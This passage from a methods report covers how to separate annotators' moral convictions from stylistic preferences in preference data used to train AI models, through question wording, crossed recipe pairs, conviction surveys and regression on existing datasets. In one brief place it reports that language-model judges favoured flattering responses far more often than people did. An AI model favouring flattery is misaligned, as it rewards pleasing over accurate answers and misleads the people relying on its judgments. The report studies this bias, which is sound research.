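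This evidence comes closest to showing that annotators' moral views reach a trained assistant. But the groups were demographic, and people of different sexes, races or politics differ in taste and experience as well as in moral conviction. To isolate the effect of moral conviction, researchers would have to measure it for each comparison, then train otherwise identical models with and without the labels it had affected. They would also need to train a third model with an equal number of other labels removed, since removing any labels can change a model.

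## Designing the annotation task to tell moral from stylistic judgments

Researchers have tested most of the techniques needed to tell moral from stylistic judgments, but separately, and mostly on tasks other than choosing between model responses. The procedure below combines them. It is a proposal, since nobody appears to have run all of it. A company would first word the question, then build pairs of responses, ask annotators about their convictions and reasons, and work out how many labels it needs. (In practice it should do the last calculation before collecting anything.)

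### Wording the question

The wording of a question affects whether people judge something morally. Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012), in *The Importance of Moral Construal*, had students evaluate more than a hundred actions, such as recycling, shoplifting and getting a flu shot. The moral question was how morally good or bad it would be to do something, the pragmatic question was how good or bad it would be for the student personally, and the hedonic question was how pleasant it would be. After each rating, students judged whether other people should do the same thing.

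In the first two experiments, with 44 and 66 students, each student rated half the actions morally and the other half pragmatically. In the third, 145 students rated every action twice, once morally and once either pragmatically or hedonically. The type of question could change from one action to the next.

| Moral / nonmoral ratings | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
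| Seconds taken to rate an action | 3.60 / 3.88 | 3.19 / 3.39 | 3.66 / 3.82 |
| Extremity (average squared distance from the mean rating) | 5.85 / 5.59 | 5.53 / 5.32 | 5.10 / 4.64 |
| Strength of the link with what others should do (β) | .93 / .83 | .75 / .70 | .72 / .58 |

Moral ratings were faster and more extreme than pragmatic ones, and more closely tied to what everybody should do. The difference in extremity was only marginally significant in the first experiment, which also labelled the two scales differently ("wrong" to "right" for moral ratings, "bad" to "good" for pragmatic ones). The later experiments used the same labels for both.

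These effects are small. Even in the third experiment, the difference in extremity moves a typical rating only about a tenth of a point further from the middle of a seven-point scale. Speed would be useless for spotting individual moral judgments, because a difference of a fifth of a second would be too small to detect in the time it takes to read two recipes. It matters more for annotation that students could switch between ways of judging within seconds when the question required it.

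The experiments don't show that people can suppress a moral reaction on request. Van Bavel and colleagues expect people to be less flexible about highly moralized actions.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a single belief specified in guidelines. In the paper's experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

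| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed criteria; disregard your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as prescriptive | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

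(Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

Röttger and colleagues credit the detailed criteria for the jump in agreement. That is plausible, but in the prompts they published, only the prescriptive group was also told to disregard personal feelings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of that instruction. The high agreement suggests that differences between annotators' moral reactions seldom changed a label. It doesn't prove that they had no such reactions, because a reaction that all 20 people shared would also have increased agreement.

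*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people gave different answers when asked whether something broke a rule than when asked about the facts the rule mentions. The study used four invented rules, covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing any rule, and a yes to at least one counted as a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the meal, outfit, dog or comment broke it. Each of the four settings had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people judged each one in each condition.

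Asking about facts produced more violation labels. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. It remained when the people asked about facts were told the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Models trained on the factual labels also found too many violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as they would have if 20 to 40 percent of the training labels had been corrupted.

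Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Part of the gap between the two conditions may instead come from careless answers, since a yes to any one of three questions counted as a violation. The conditions differed significantly for 37.8 percent of individual meals but only 3.5 percent of comments, which is no more than chance could produce at their 5 percent significance threshold.

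In the steak dinner example, a company that wants to know whether a response breaks its guideline against unrequested moral comment should ask annotators that question directly. If it asks only whether the response mentions animal welfare and then decides for itself whether the guideline was broken, it may count as violations remarks that annotators would have excused as too mild. Neither question measures an annotator's moral conviction.

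Later studies suggest that good guidelines help less than one might hope and that task layout also matters. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), pairs of annotators classified sentences as subjective or objective and recorded which of 12 guidelines they had applied. Recording the guidelines took extra time and didn't lead the annotators to a shared interpretation. After discussion, they settled 72 cases by adopting one annotator's choice of guidelines, 15 by combining both choices and 25 by agreeing on something else. Such records could still help in a study of moral reactions, because an annotator who can't name a guideline behind a choice may have relied on personal values.

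In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 American annotators the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language but five different layouts. Annotators labelled 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech when both questions appeared on one screen, and 33.5 percent when they judged a whole batch for hate speech before starting on offensive language. Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. Replacing people with language models wouldn't avoid the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under 12 task designs and found that their labels were reliable but varied with the design.

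A company that cares about writing quality could ask annotators "Which response is better written?", list criteria such as clarity, flow and economy with worked examples, and tell them to ignore whether they approve of what each response recommends. Nobody knows how well this last instruction works, so the company should test it by randomly giving some annotators a different question about the same pairs, such as "Which response should an assistant give?" If annotators who object to eating meat favour the response about animal welfare under the second question but choose like everyone else under the first, they can set their conviction aside when asked. If they favour it under both, the question alone hasn't kept their moral views out of their judgments about writing.

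### Building crossed response pairs

In ordinary preference data, a response with a moral comment is usually also longer or differently organised. A crossed design varies these things separately. The steak recipe could include one of these two comments:

- "Before you buy the steak, it may be worth thinking about how the animal lived and died."
- "Before you serve the steak, it may be worth thinking about which red wine would suit it."

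Both sentences have 17 words, almost the same grammar and the same gently advisory tone. The second doesn't name a wine, because a specific recommendation would help the cook in a way the first comment doesn't. Adding each comment to two versions of the same recipe, one a numbered list and the other a paragraph, makes four responses.

| Pair | What differs | What the choices can show |
|---|---|---|
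| Animals v. wine, both lists or both paragraphs | Subject of the comment | Whether annotators react to the subject when length and layout are equal |
| List v. paragraph, both with wine | Layout | How much annotators like lists when there is no moral comment |
| List v. paragraph, both with animals | Layout | Whether they like lists as much when there is a moral comment |
| Animals in a list v. wine in a paragraph, and the reverse | Both | How much layout they will give up to get or avoid the moral comment |

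Suppose 70 percent of annotators choose the list when both recipes mention wine, but only 55 percent do when both mention animals. The moral comment would then have changed how they judged layout, even though it appeared in both responses. Pairs that differ in both layout and moral comment are closer to real feedback data, and they also show whether a moral reaction outweighs a stylistic preference.

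A fifth response with no comment is worth adding, because comparing it with the wine version shows how annotators feel about any unrequested remark. Without that comparison, a researcher who found that annotators prefer the plain recipe to the one with the comment about animals might attribute this to the moral content, even if annotators only disliked the extra remark.

The average choice can still mislead, because annotators who object to eating meat and annotators who object to lecturing will tend to choose opposite comments, and their choices may cancel out. The task therefore needs to combine the crossed pairs with a measure of each annotator's conviction.

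Tone is harder to vary than layout because changing it can also change the moral content. A stern remark about slaughter is a stronger moral criticism than a gentle one, whereas a stern remark about wine is just odd. Changing the tone also usually requires rewriting the whole text, which can introduce other differences. To deal with this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a response to add a feature, such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other, not with the original, so that any general polish the model added would be in both. A researcher testing a single comment doesn't need to do this and can paste the sentence into an otherwise identical recipe.

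Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and kept the majority verdict. That suited their purpose of comparing models with people, but a study of moral reactions should keep every individual choice. If one annotator in three objects to eating meat, a majority vote will usually hide the objection. Their results are also a reason to test the pairs on people rather than language models. The models they used as judges chose the more flattering response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

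Length needs closer control here than in many benchmarks. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests automated judges for bias, limits the effect of length by excluding pairs in which the rejected response is more than twice as long as the chosen one. That may be enough for a large benchmark, but in a study of the effect of a single sentence, it would let the two responses differ by many times the length of that sentence.

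Before the main study, a separate group should check that the pairs differ as intended. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give a good example in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, although they built their pairs to study how language models work internally. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed by a moral standard, by another standard (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or quality of evidence) or only in how good a thing or situation was. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose rated, from 0 to 3, how much each difference was a matter of each standard.

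Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators saw the intended kind of difference and the median moral rating was high enough for moral pairs or low enough for pairs about other standards. Of 242 pairs, 227 passed. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 on the moral scale and the others averaged 0.2, so people can tell the two kinds apart when researchers write clear examples.

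A study of annotators should use the ratings but not the whole rule, because requiring agreement that the comment on animals is a moral matter would remove the pairs on which people's convictions differ. The check is more useful for the comment meant to be neutral. Wine is a moral matter for some people, including many who avoid alcohol for religious reasons. If several raters give the wine comment a 2 or 3, the researchers should replace it with one on a less morally charged topic, such as which plates to use.

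The study should include several dozen prompts on different subjects, because with only one recipe, annotators may be reacting to something peculiar about those two sentences. Some prompts should involve possible harm to other people, and others should have no apparent moral side. The ordinary prompts also help disguise the study's purpose. Feinberg and colleagues suspected that some meat eaters resisted their videos because the aim was obvious, and annotators might do the same after several remarks about animals. The software should randomize which response appears on the left.

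### Asking about moral conviction

The standard items for measuring moral conviction come from surveys about issues like abortion. The usual item is about core moral beliefs, and Skitka and colleagues list a version that adds a second item about "fundamental questions of right and wrong". To use these items for annotation, researchers would have to replace the issue with a single feature of a response. The other items below are additions to the standard ones.

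| Measures | Question about the recipe | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | How much are your feelings about the comment on animals connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) |
| Moral conviction | How much are those feelings based on fundamental questions of right and wrong? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) |
| Direction | Does including this comment make the response morally worse or better? | −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better) |
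| Importance | How important is it to you whether a recipe includes a comment like this? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (very) |
| Universality | Should all assistants everywhere be prohibited from making such comments, or required to make them? | 1 (prohibited) to 7 (required) |

The questions need to name a specific feature of the response. An annotator who reports a strong moral conviction about "Response B" might mean the remark about animals, the beef or the cheerful tone. Annotators who see the wine version should answer the same questions about the comment on wine, to show how much conviction people report about a remark that hardly anyone moralizes. If the average for wine is 2 out of 5, a score of 2 for animals is weak evidence that an annotator moralizes the remark.

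The item on direction is necessary because the conviction items measure only strength. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong and someone who thinks lecturing is wrong could both answer 5, for opposite reasons. But the item might not capture a person who holds both convictions, so it may be better to ask separately about eating meat and about giving unrequested moral advice.

The questionnaire should ask about importance because people can care a lot about something without moralizing it. The universality item is adapted from one in Van Bavel and colleagues' later experiments. Researchers shouldn't average either item into the conviction score. Skitka and colleagues object to measures that mix conviction with importance or with the expected consequences of conviction, such as universality. If the score already includes universality, researchers can't use it to test whether annotators with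 strong convictions want the same standard for every user.

These adapted questions are untested, and some annotators may choose a middle answer to be polite. A pilot could check whether people who say they are vegetarian for moral reasons score higher on the comment about animals than people who avoid meat for their health.

The timing of a question matters as much as its content. In Feinberg and colleagues' model of moralization, a reminder that an issue is morally relevant is enough to restart the process, and a question about core moral beliefs is such a reminder. The students in Van Bavel's study changed how they judged as soon as the question changed. An annotator who has just answered a question about right and wrong may therefore look for and find something moral in the next two recipes.

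Evidence on whether the order of steps in a labelling task affects judgments is mixed. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3 percent when it followed a question about offensive language. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between verdicts given before and after participants had checked the facts. Neither study included a question about moral conviction.

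Conviction questions should therefore come after the choice. But this protects only the first choice, because an annotator who has answered the questions for one pair will have them in mind when judging the next. One solution is to collect all the choices first, then show a few of the pairs again and ask about those. Annotators may be tired by then, as Kern and colleagues suspected theirs were in the second batches, so the questions should cover perhaps five pairs. Another solution is to ask a random subset of annotators after each choice and never ask the rest. Any difference between the two groups' choices is then an estimate of how much the questions themselves prompted moral judgment.

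When asked afterwards, people may adjust their answers to justify what they chose. Someone who picked the wine recipe almost at random might then decide that lecturing people is wrong. To check for this, a company could survey another random group about meat and moral advice a few weeks before they start annotating. Luttrell and Togans found in longitudinal studies that moral attitudes are fairly stable, so the answers should still be informative. If conviction predicts choices only when people report it afterwards, much of the apparent effect is probably people justifying their choices.

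### Collecting and coding written reasons

Questionnaires cover only the features that researchers thought of, while a written reason can reveal others. The request for a reason should be neutral, such as "What made you choose this response?", and should also come after the choice. Limiting the length saves time but loses information. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of preference labels, explained each choice in one or two sentences, averaging 215 characters. Explanations in an earlier version without that limit averaged 483 characters and mentioned each measured quality, such as correctness, more often. Someone who is allowed one sentence may write "clearer steps" without mentioning that a remark about animals also bothered them.

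*HelpSteer3-Preference* sorts its explanations by keyword, so that "accurate" counts as a mention of correctness. This method finds few false matches but misses many real ones. It would probably make more errors of both kinds with moral reasons. The most common moral words in English have other uses, so a search for "moral", "wrong" or "should" would match "the cooking time is wrong", which is a complaint about accuracy. It would also miss "it made me feel like a murderer", which contains none of those words.

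People or language models therefore have to read the reasons. The scheme below is a proposal that adapts the standards Liga and colleagues used.

| Code | Example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "Nobody should be joking about how a calf dies" | Judges conduct as wrong regardless of taste or custom |
| Stylistic | "I like numbered steps" | Concerns the form of the response |
| Accuracy or usefulness | "Ten minutes a side would ruin it" | Concerns whether the recipe works |
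| Manners | "An assistant isn't supposed to comment on my dinner" | Appeals to what is customary |
| Unclear | "Too preachy" | Could be a complaint about tone, manners or disrespect |

A reason can have several codes. Coders need an "unclear" code, because otherwise they would have to guess what "preachy" means and record their guesses as data. A company that can contact its annotators could ask them a follow-up question, such as whether the remark would still bother them if most users liked it.

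Coders shouldn't know which response the annotator chose or how the annotator answered the conviction questions. Otherwise they may read "disrespectful" as moral when it comes from someone with a high conviction score. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used three language models to apply 14 codes to 95 people's reasons for preferring one AI adviser to another, without showing the models which adviser each person had chosen. By contrast, the instructions for coding feedback in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) include whether the user liked or disliked the response. This makes sense when likes and dislikes have different lists of possible reasons, but it can influence how the model codes the feedback.

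The three model coders in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which coded the values in people's descriptions of what they want from AI, two human coders reached only 0.49, and a human and a language model reached 0.55. The tasks were different, so the figures don't show that models are better coders. Models trained on similar text may also agree because they make the same mistakes. It would be sensible to have at least two people code a few hundred reasons, settle their disagreements, and check the model's codes against the result, especially where moral reasons are hard to tell from manners.

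High agreement doesn't help if the codes are too broad. The most common code in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, applied to 31 of the 95 answers, was that the adviser matched the participant's "thinking, values, or choices". This code would cover both a shared taste and a shared moral conviction.

People often don't know why they chose something. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found something similar in preference annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. For four of each person's choices, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. About 91 percent of these swaps went unreported, and many people praised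 the response they had rejected. One person chose one explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

The 91 percent figure probably overstates how little annotators know about their reasons. The explanation page showed only one response, so they couldn't compare it with the other. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the written explanation said so. When answers to a later questionnaire were also counted, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Some explanations also matched the original choice, as if the person remembered the reason without noticing the change. People may notice swaps more often when the choice is moral. In an earlier study of moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes, although they were defending their own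 opinions rather than judging unfamiliar text.

The reasons people give for preferring a response seem to describe their impression of it better than they identify what caused that impression. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models. People's reasons for their choices were more closely related to how they perceived the chosen response than to measurable features of the text. Their general statements of priorities were also a poor guide to the features they rewarded. Concrete requests were a better guide. For example, once someone had told a model to be brief, long responses earned less extra credit from that person, including in later conversations.

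People may underestimate how much their values matter, though the same data are only weak evidence of this. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of values at 54 out of 100 on average, the lowest of the seven qualities. When they rated values as a reason for their actual choices, the average was 67. But about three in five conversations were about values or controversial topics, and participants could skip the question when values seemed irrelevant, so the second average would be higher even if people knew exactly how much their values mattered to them.

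An annotator's written reasons are therefore best treated as hypotheses, which the crossed pairs can test. Someone who calls the response about animals "too long" should also reject the equally long one about wine when the alternative is the plain recipe. If they reject only the one about animals, length wasn't the reason. An annotator who writes that lecturing is wrong should also reject responses that make moral comments on other subjects, including comments they agree with.

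### How many labels the study needs

Suppose 55 percent of annotators with a strong conviction about eating meat choose the comment on animals, compared with 45 percent of annotators without one. The usual formula for the number of labels needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages as fractions. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation gives 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 independent labels per group.

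The difference between the groups is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number.

| Choices in the two groups | Independent labels per group |
|---|---|
| 60% v. 40% | about 95 |
| 55% v. 45% | about 390 |
| 52.5% v. 47.5% | about 1,570 |

Moral values only weakly predicted ratings of harm and offensiveness in earlier studies, so a company shouldn't count on a difference of 20 points. Differences might be larger here than in those studies because the questions concern conviction about a particular comment, but the company would need to run a pilot to find out.

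"Independent" means one label per annotator. When one person labels many pairs, the labels tend to be similar, and treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. For this reason, Van Bavel and colleagues used a statistical model that groups ratings by participant. A rough correction is to multiply the required number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person. If each annotator judges 20 pairs and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the study needs about 1,130 labels per group, or 57 annotators. If ρ is 0.3, it needs about 2,610 labels per group, or 131 annotators.

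Repeated labelling thus requires more labels but fewer people, though it can reduce the number of people only so far. With ρ at 0.3, a study would need almost 120 annotators per group even if each judged thousands of pairs, because each new label from the same person adds so little information. Labels on the same pair also resemble one another, so a study with hundreds of annotators and only three recipes can provide a lot of evidence about those recipes but little about other prompts.

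The two groups will rarely be the same size. The comparison requires roughly 205 people with a strong conviction about eating meat. If 5 percent of annotators have that conviction, a random sample would need about 4,100 people, each giving one label. Finding these people with a short survey beforehand and inviting more of them is cheaper, but researchers would then have to reweight the results before using them to estimate how common moral reactions are in the company's data.

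People with strong convictions about meat might also differ from others in their taste in recipes, so a stronger test than comparing the groups on moral pairs alone is to check whether the gap between them is larger on pairs that differ in moral comment than on pairs that differ only in layout. This test uses four percentages instead of two. With independent labels, detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps takes about 780 labels for each percentage, or 3,100 in all, four times as many as comparing the groups on moral pairs alone. Having the same annotators judge both kinds of pair reduces this number, because any general habit, such as always favouring the response on the left, affects both gaps equally.

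## Separating the two in labels already collected

Most developers already have preference labels collected without crossed pairs or questions about moral conviction. They can use statistical methods to find which features of a response made annotators more likely to choose it, but they can't tell why annotators cared about those features without also knowing something about the annotators.

### Extracting features from response pairs

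Researchers used to pick a feature, such as length or flattery, and measure whether annotators liked it, so they could find only the preferences they thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released as a preprint in October 2025) uses a four-step method to identify the features from the data instead.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a record of how the two responses differ, but no reader could interpret the individual numbers.
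2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for a typical pair. Because it can use so few, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as lists against paragraphs. In the steak example, a feature for animal welfare would be positive if response A contained the remark, negative if B did, and zero if neither did.
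3. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes in words what the responses with more of it have in common. Another model then applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
4. For each remaining feature, a logistic regression estimates how it affects the choice:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

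Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count and β is the weight of interest. Without the length term, any feature common in long answers would look popular, because annotators often prefer longer answers.

About 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed the test in the third step. The average correlation across all features was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough, and Movva and colleagues advise reading actual pairs before drawing conclusions.

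The first three steps don't use the labels. They show what a dataset could be used to measure, which is worth knowing before paying for annotation. For example, if paired responses never differ in moral comment, no analysis of the labels can show whether annotators like moral comment.

Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict choices by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to one that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. On average they achieved 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranged from 93 percent on LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena) to 30 percent on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant. An auditor who relied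 on the features for HH-RLHF would therefore miss most of what a reward model learns from it.

The features also resemble the reasons annotators give. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair. It found a match for 60.4 percent of the explanations, against 33.3 percent when it compared them with four inactive features. The comparison ignored direction, so an explanation that praised eco-friendly advice would match a sustainability feature even if most annotators rejected such advice. The result is good evidence that the features concern things annotators notice, but weak evidence of their motives.

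### What annotators chose in each dataset

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
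| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Community Alignment | Offers practical steps, not advice about mindset | +17 points |

Each figure is the win rate of responses that have more of the feature than their rivals, minus the win rate of responses that have less. A change of −34 points therefore means that a response emphasizing sustainability more than its rival won roughly 33 percent of the time, while the rival won 67 percent.

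LMArena users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, whereas HH-RLHF annotators voted against responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. Flippant jokes made people more likely to prefer a response on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets, as many do, trains one reward model on opposite preferences.

### Why a rejected response need not mean a moral objection

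Responses that brought up sustainability did very badly in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators probably rejected them because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. Another asked for help building a first website, and the losing response began with web hosts that run on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

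That is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from examples and didn't test it. In a third example, a user asked what was driving the growth of remote work. Sustainability is on topic there, and an annotator might have rejected it as a poor explanation. Another annotator might have thought it disrespectful to lecture someone about party clothes. That would be a moralized judgment, but not one against the environment. All of these annotators would have produced the same label.

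An auditor could test the off-topic explanation by separating prompts that ask about environmental impact from those that don't. If irrelevance is the problem, the penalty should be smaller in the first group, and other irrelevant asides should lose about as often as environmental ones. The published method is poorly suited to this test because it embeds only the responses. Including the prompt barely improved prediction on average, although on HH-RLHF, terms that combined prompt and response raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Even if both predictions held, the smaller penalty would be ambiguous, because environmental advice is no longer a lecture when the user has asked for it.

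Another Community Alignment feature is closer to the steak example. Annotators preferred responses that gave concrete suggestions to ones that turned the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. They may have objected to the moralizing, but they could also have rejected the critiques only because they replaced practical advice. The steak example differs because the remark about animals is added to a complete recipe.

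The votes on harmful requests are no easier to interpret. LMArena users write their own prompts, so someone who asks for an explicit story and picks the story over a refusal may want the story, or may think it wrong for a company to police fiction. An HH-RLHF annotator who rejects advice on committing a crime may be morally appalled, or may be following instructions to prefer harmless answers.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may predict annotators' choices without causing them, because it may only accompany something else that annotators like. They add that a model can learn the feature anyway. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) altered the training data for 5 percent of prompts so that the example answers and the preferred responses showed a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or overconfidence. The trained model then showed the trait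 much more often on ordinary prompts. A reward model trained on Community Alignment could similarly learn to penalize mentions of sustainability on all prompts, including those that ask about it.

### Flipping unsafe labels

A developer can sometimes act on a feature without knowing why raters favor or reject it. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs in which one response most clearly refused a harmful request and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them. They then trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

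Without the swaps, the reward model got 8.9 percent of the safety questions right, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. With 1,000 swaps it got 46.2 percent. The paper's abstract calls this a 37 percent gain, meaning 37 percentage points, since the score rose to about five times its original level. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

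The same swaps changed LMArena's model rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Flipping 1,000 labels had a large effect on what the reward model learned about safety, even though the dataset combined releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering. Nobody knew which votes had a moral motive, so the experiment didn't remove moral contamination. The researchers could flip the labels because they had decided which response was right, regardless of why users had voted against it. An auditor who suspects that a dislike of lecturing has affected judgments of writing quality can't do this, because either response could be the better-written one.

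### Estimating weights for individual annotators

Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also study which preferences differ between people. They gave each annotator a separate weight for a feature and assumed these weights follow a normal distribution. Its mean is the average preference, and its standard deviation measures how much people differ.

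| A response that... | Average weight | Standard deviation | Estimated share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Emphasizes sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| Gives practical suggestions, not an ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | about 11% |

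The researchers report the 18 percent figure, and the other shares follow from the means and standard deviations in the table. Annotators disagreed most about layout, which nearly everyone considered a matter of taste, so strong, lasting disagreement is not a sign of moral conviction.

The weights for sustainability also varied with annotators' politics and country, so irrelevance is less likely to be the whole explanation. But political groups could differ in how relevant they find the topic. The published results don't show which groups disliked sustainability more.

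Movva and colleagues gave each annotator an individual weight for only one feature, the preference for paragraphs or lists. Using 16 conversations per annotator improved predictions of that person's other choices slightly, raising the AUC by up to 1.1 percent. They suggest personalizing harmless features like layout but not political ones, so that users don't end up in echo chambers. Most annotators supply too few labels to estimate many individual weights at once. *From Weights to Words* (2026) addresses this shortage by collecting feedback in words and learning preferences over a small set of interpretable features.

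An individual weight still only summarizes choices. An annotator with a positive weight for animal welfare may think eating meat is wrong or may just enjoy a thoughtful aside. Telling these apart requires information that doesn't come from the labels.

### Adding moral conviction to the model

A company that can still contact its annotators could survey them about their convictions and link the answers to their old labels. The survey could use questions like those proposed for new annotation tasks. The following example uses invented numbers.

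Suppose annotators had to choose the better written of two steak recipes. The recipes were equally clear and equally long, but one ended with a comment on animal welfare and the other with a comment on wine. Let c be how strongly an annotator believes that eating meat is wrong, in standard deviations above the average. Let p be the probability that the annotator chooses the recipe with the welfare comment, and suppose its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are −0.2 + 0.9c.

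| Annotators | Log-odds | Share choosing the welfare comment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong conviction (c = 1) | 0.7 | 67% |
| Weak conviction (c = −1) | −1.1 | 25% |
| Both groups in equal numbers | −0.16 | 46% |

One group usually chooses the comment and the other usually rejects it, but a single reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn a score difference of −0.16, as if everyone mildly disliked it.

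The pooled figure also depends on which annotators are working. If four fifths of them had weak convictions, 33 percent of labels would favour the welfare comment, and the learned difference would be −0.69. The reward model would then score that comment clearly lower than the alternative, although no annotator had changed their mind.

Averages can hide moral contamination almost completely. Someone with average conviction (c = 0) would choose the welfare comment 45 percent of the time, which is very close to the pooled 46 percent. Yet the strong group's choices are 22 percentage points above that level and the weak group's are 20 points below it. (The comparison is with average conviction. The model doesn't say what someone with no moral view of meat would choose, unless the survey's scale has a meaningful zero.)

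The −0.2 in the formula applies to everyone and could reflect a general dislike of irrelevant remarks. The 0.9 measures how much choices depend on conviction. Because the task was only about writing, that dependence may be moral contamination.

Real data contain many different pairs, so the regression has to record which response has the moral comment:

P(first response chosen) = σ(α + βm + δcm + γℓ)

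Here m is 1 if only the first response has the comment, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is again the difference in length. The term δcm is the interaction between the comment and the annotator's conviction. In the example, β is −0.2 and δ is 0.9. A term for conviction alone is unnecessary if the order of responses was random, because objecting to meat gives an annotator no reason to prefer whichever recipe comes first.

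The model should also give each annotator an individual weight for m, as Movva and colleagues did for layout. Some people like or dislike asides for reasons unrelated to meat, and one person's labels are not independent of each other.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) illustrates why this matters. It analyzes four datasets of harmful language with a model that gives each annotator and each text its own baseline rating. An earlier analysis of the POPQUORN dataset had found effects of annotator traits, but in the new model no trait had a clear effect by itself. Maurer and colleagues think the annotator baselines may be the reason. A baseline helps with ratings because some people rate everything as more offensive. In a choice between two responses, that tendency cancels out, so the weight for m has to vary between annotators instead.

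Their results also support asking about the specific comment instead of general values. In the largest of the four datasets, only two annotator characteristics predicted ratings in all three samples they examined: whether the person was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they thought it should be removed. Both questions nearly repeat the rating question, which probably explains much of their success. A question about conviction should therefore be about eating meat or moral advice, not about which recipe the annotator liked.

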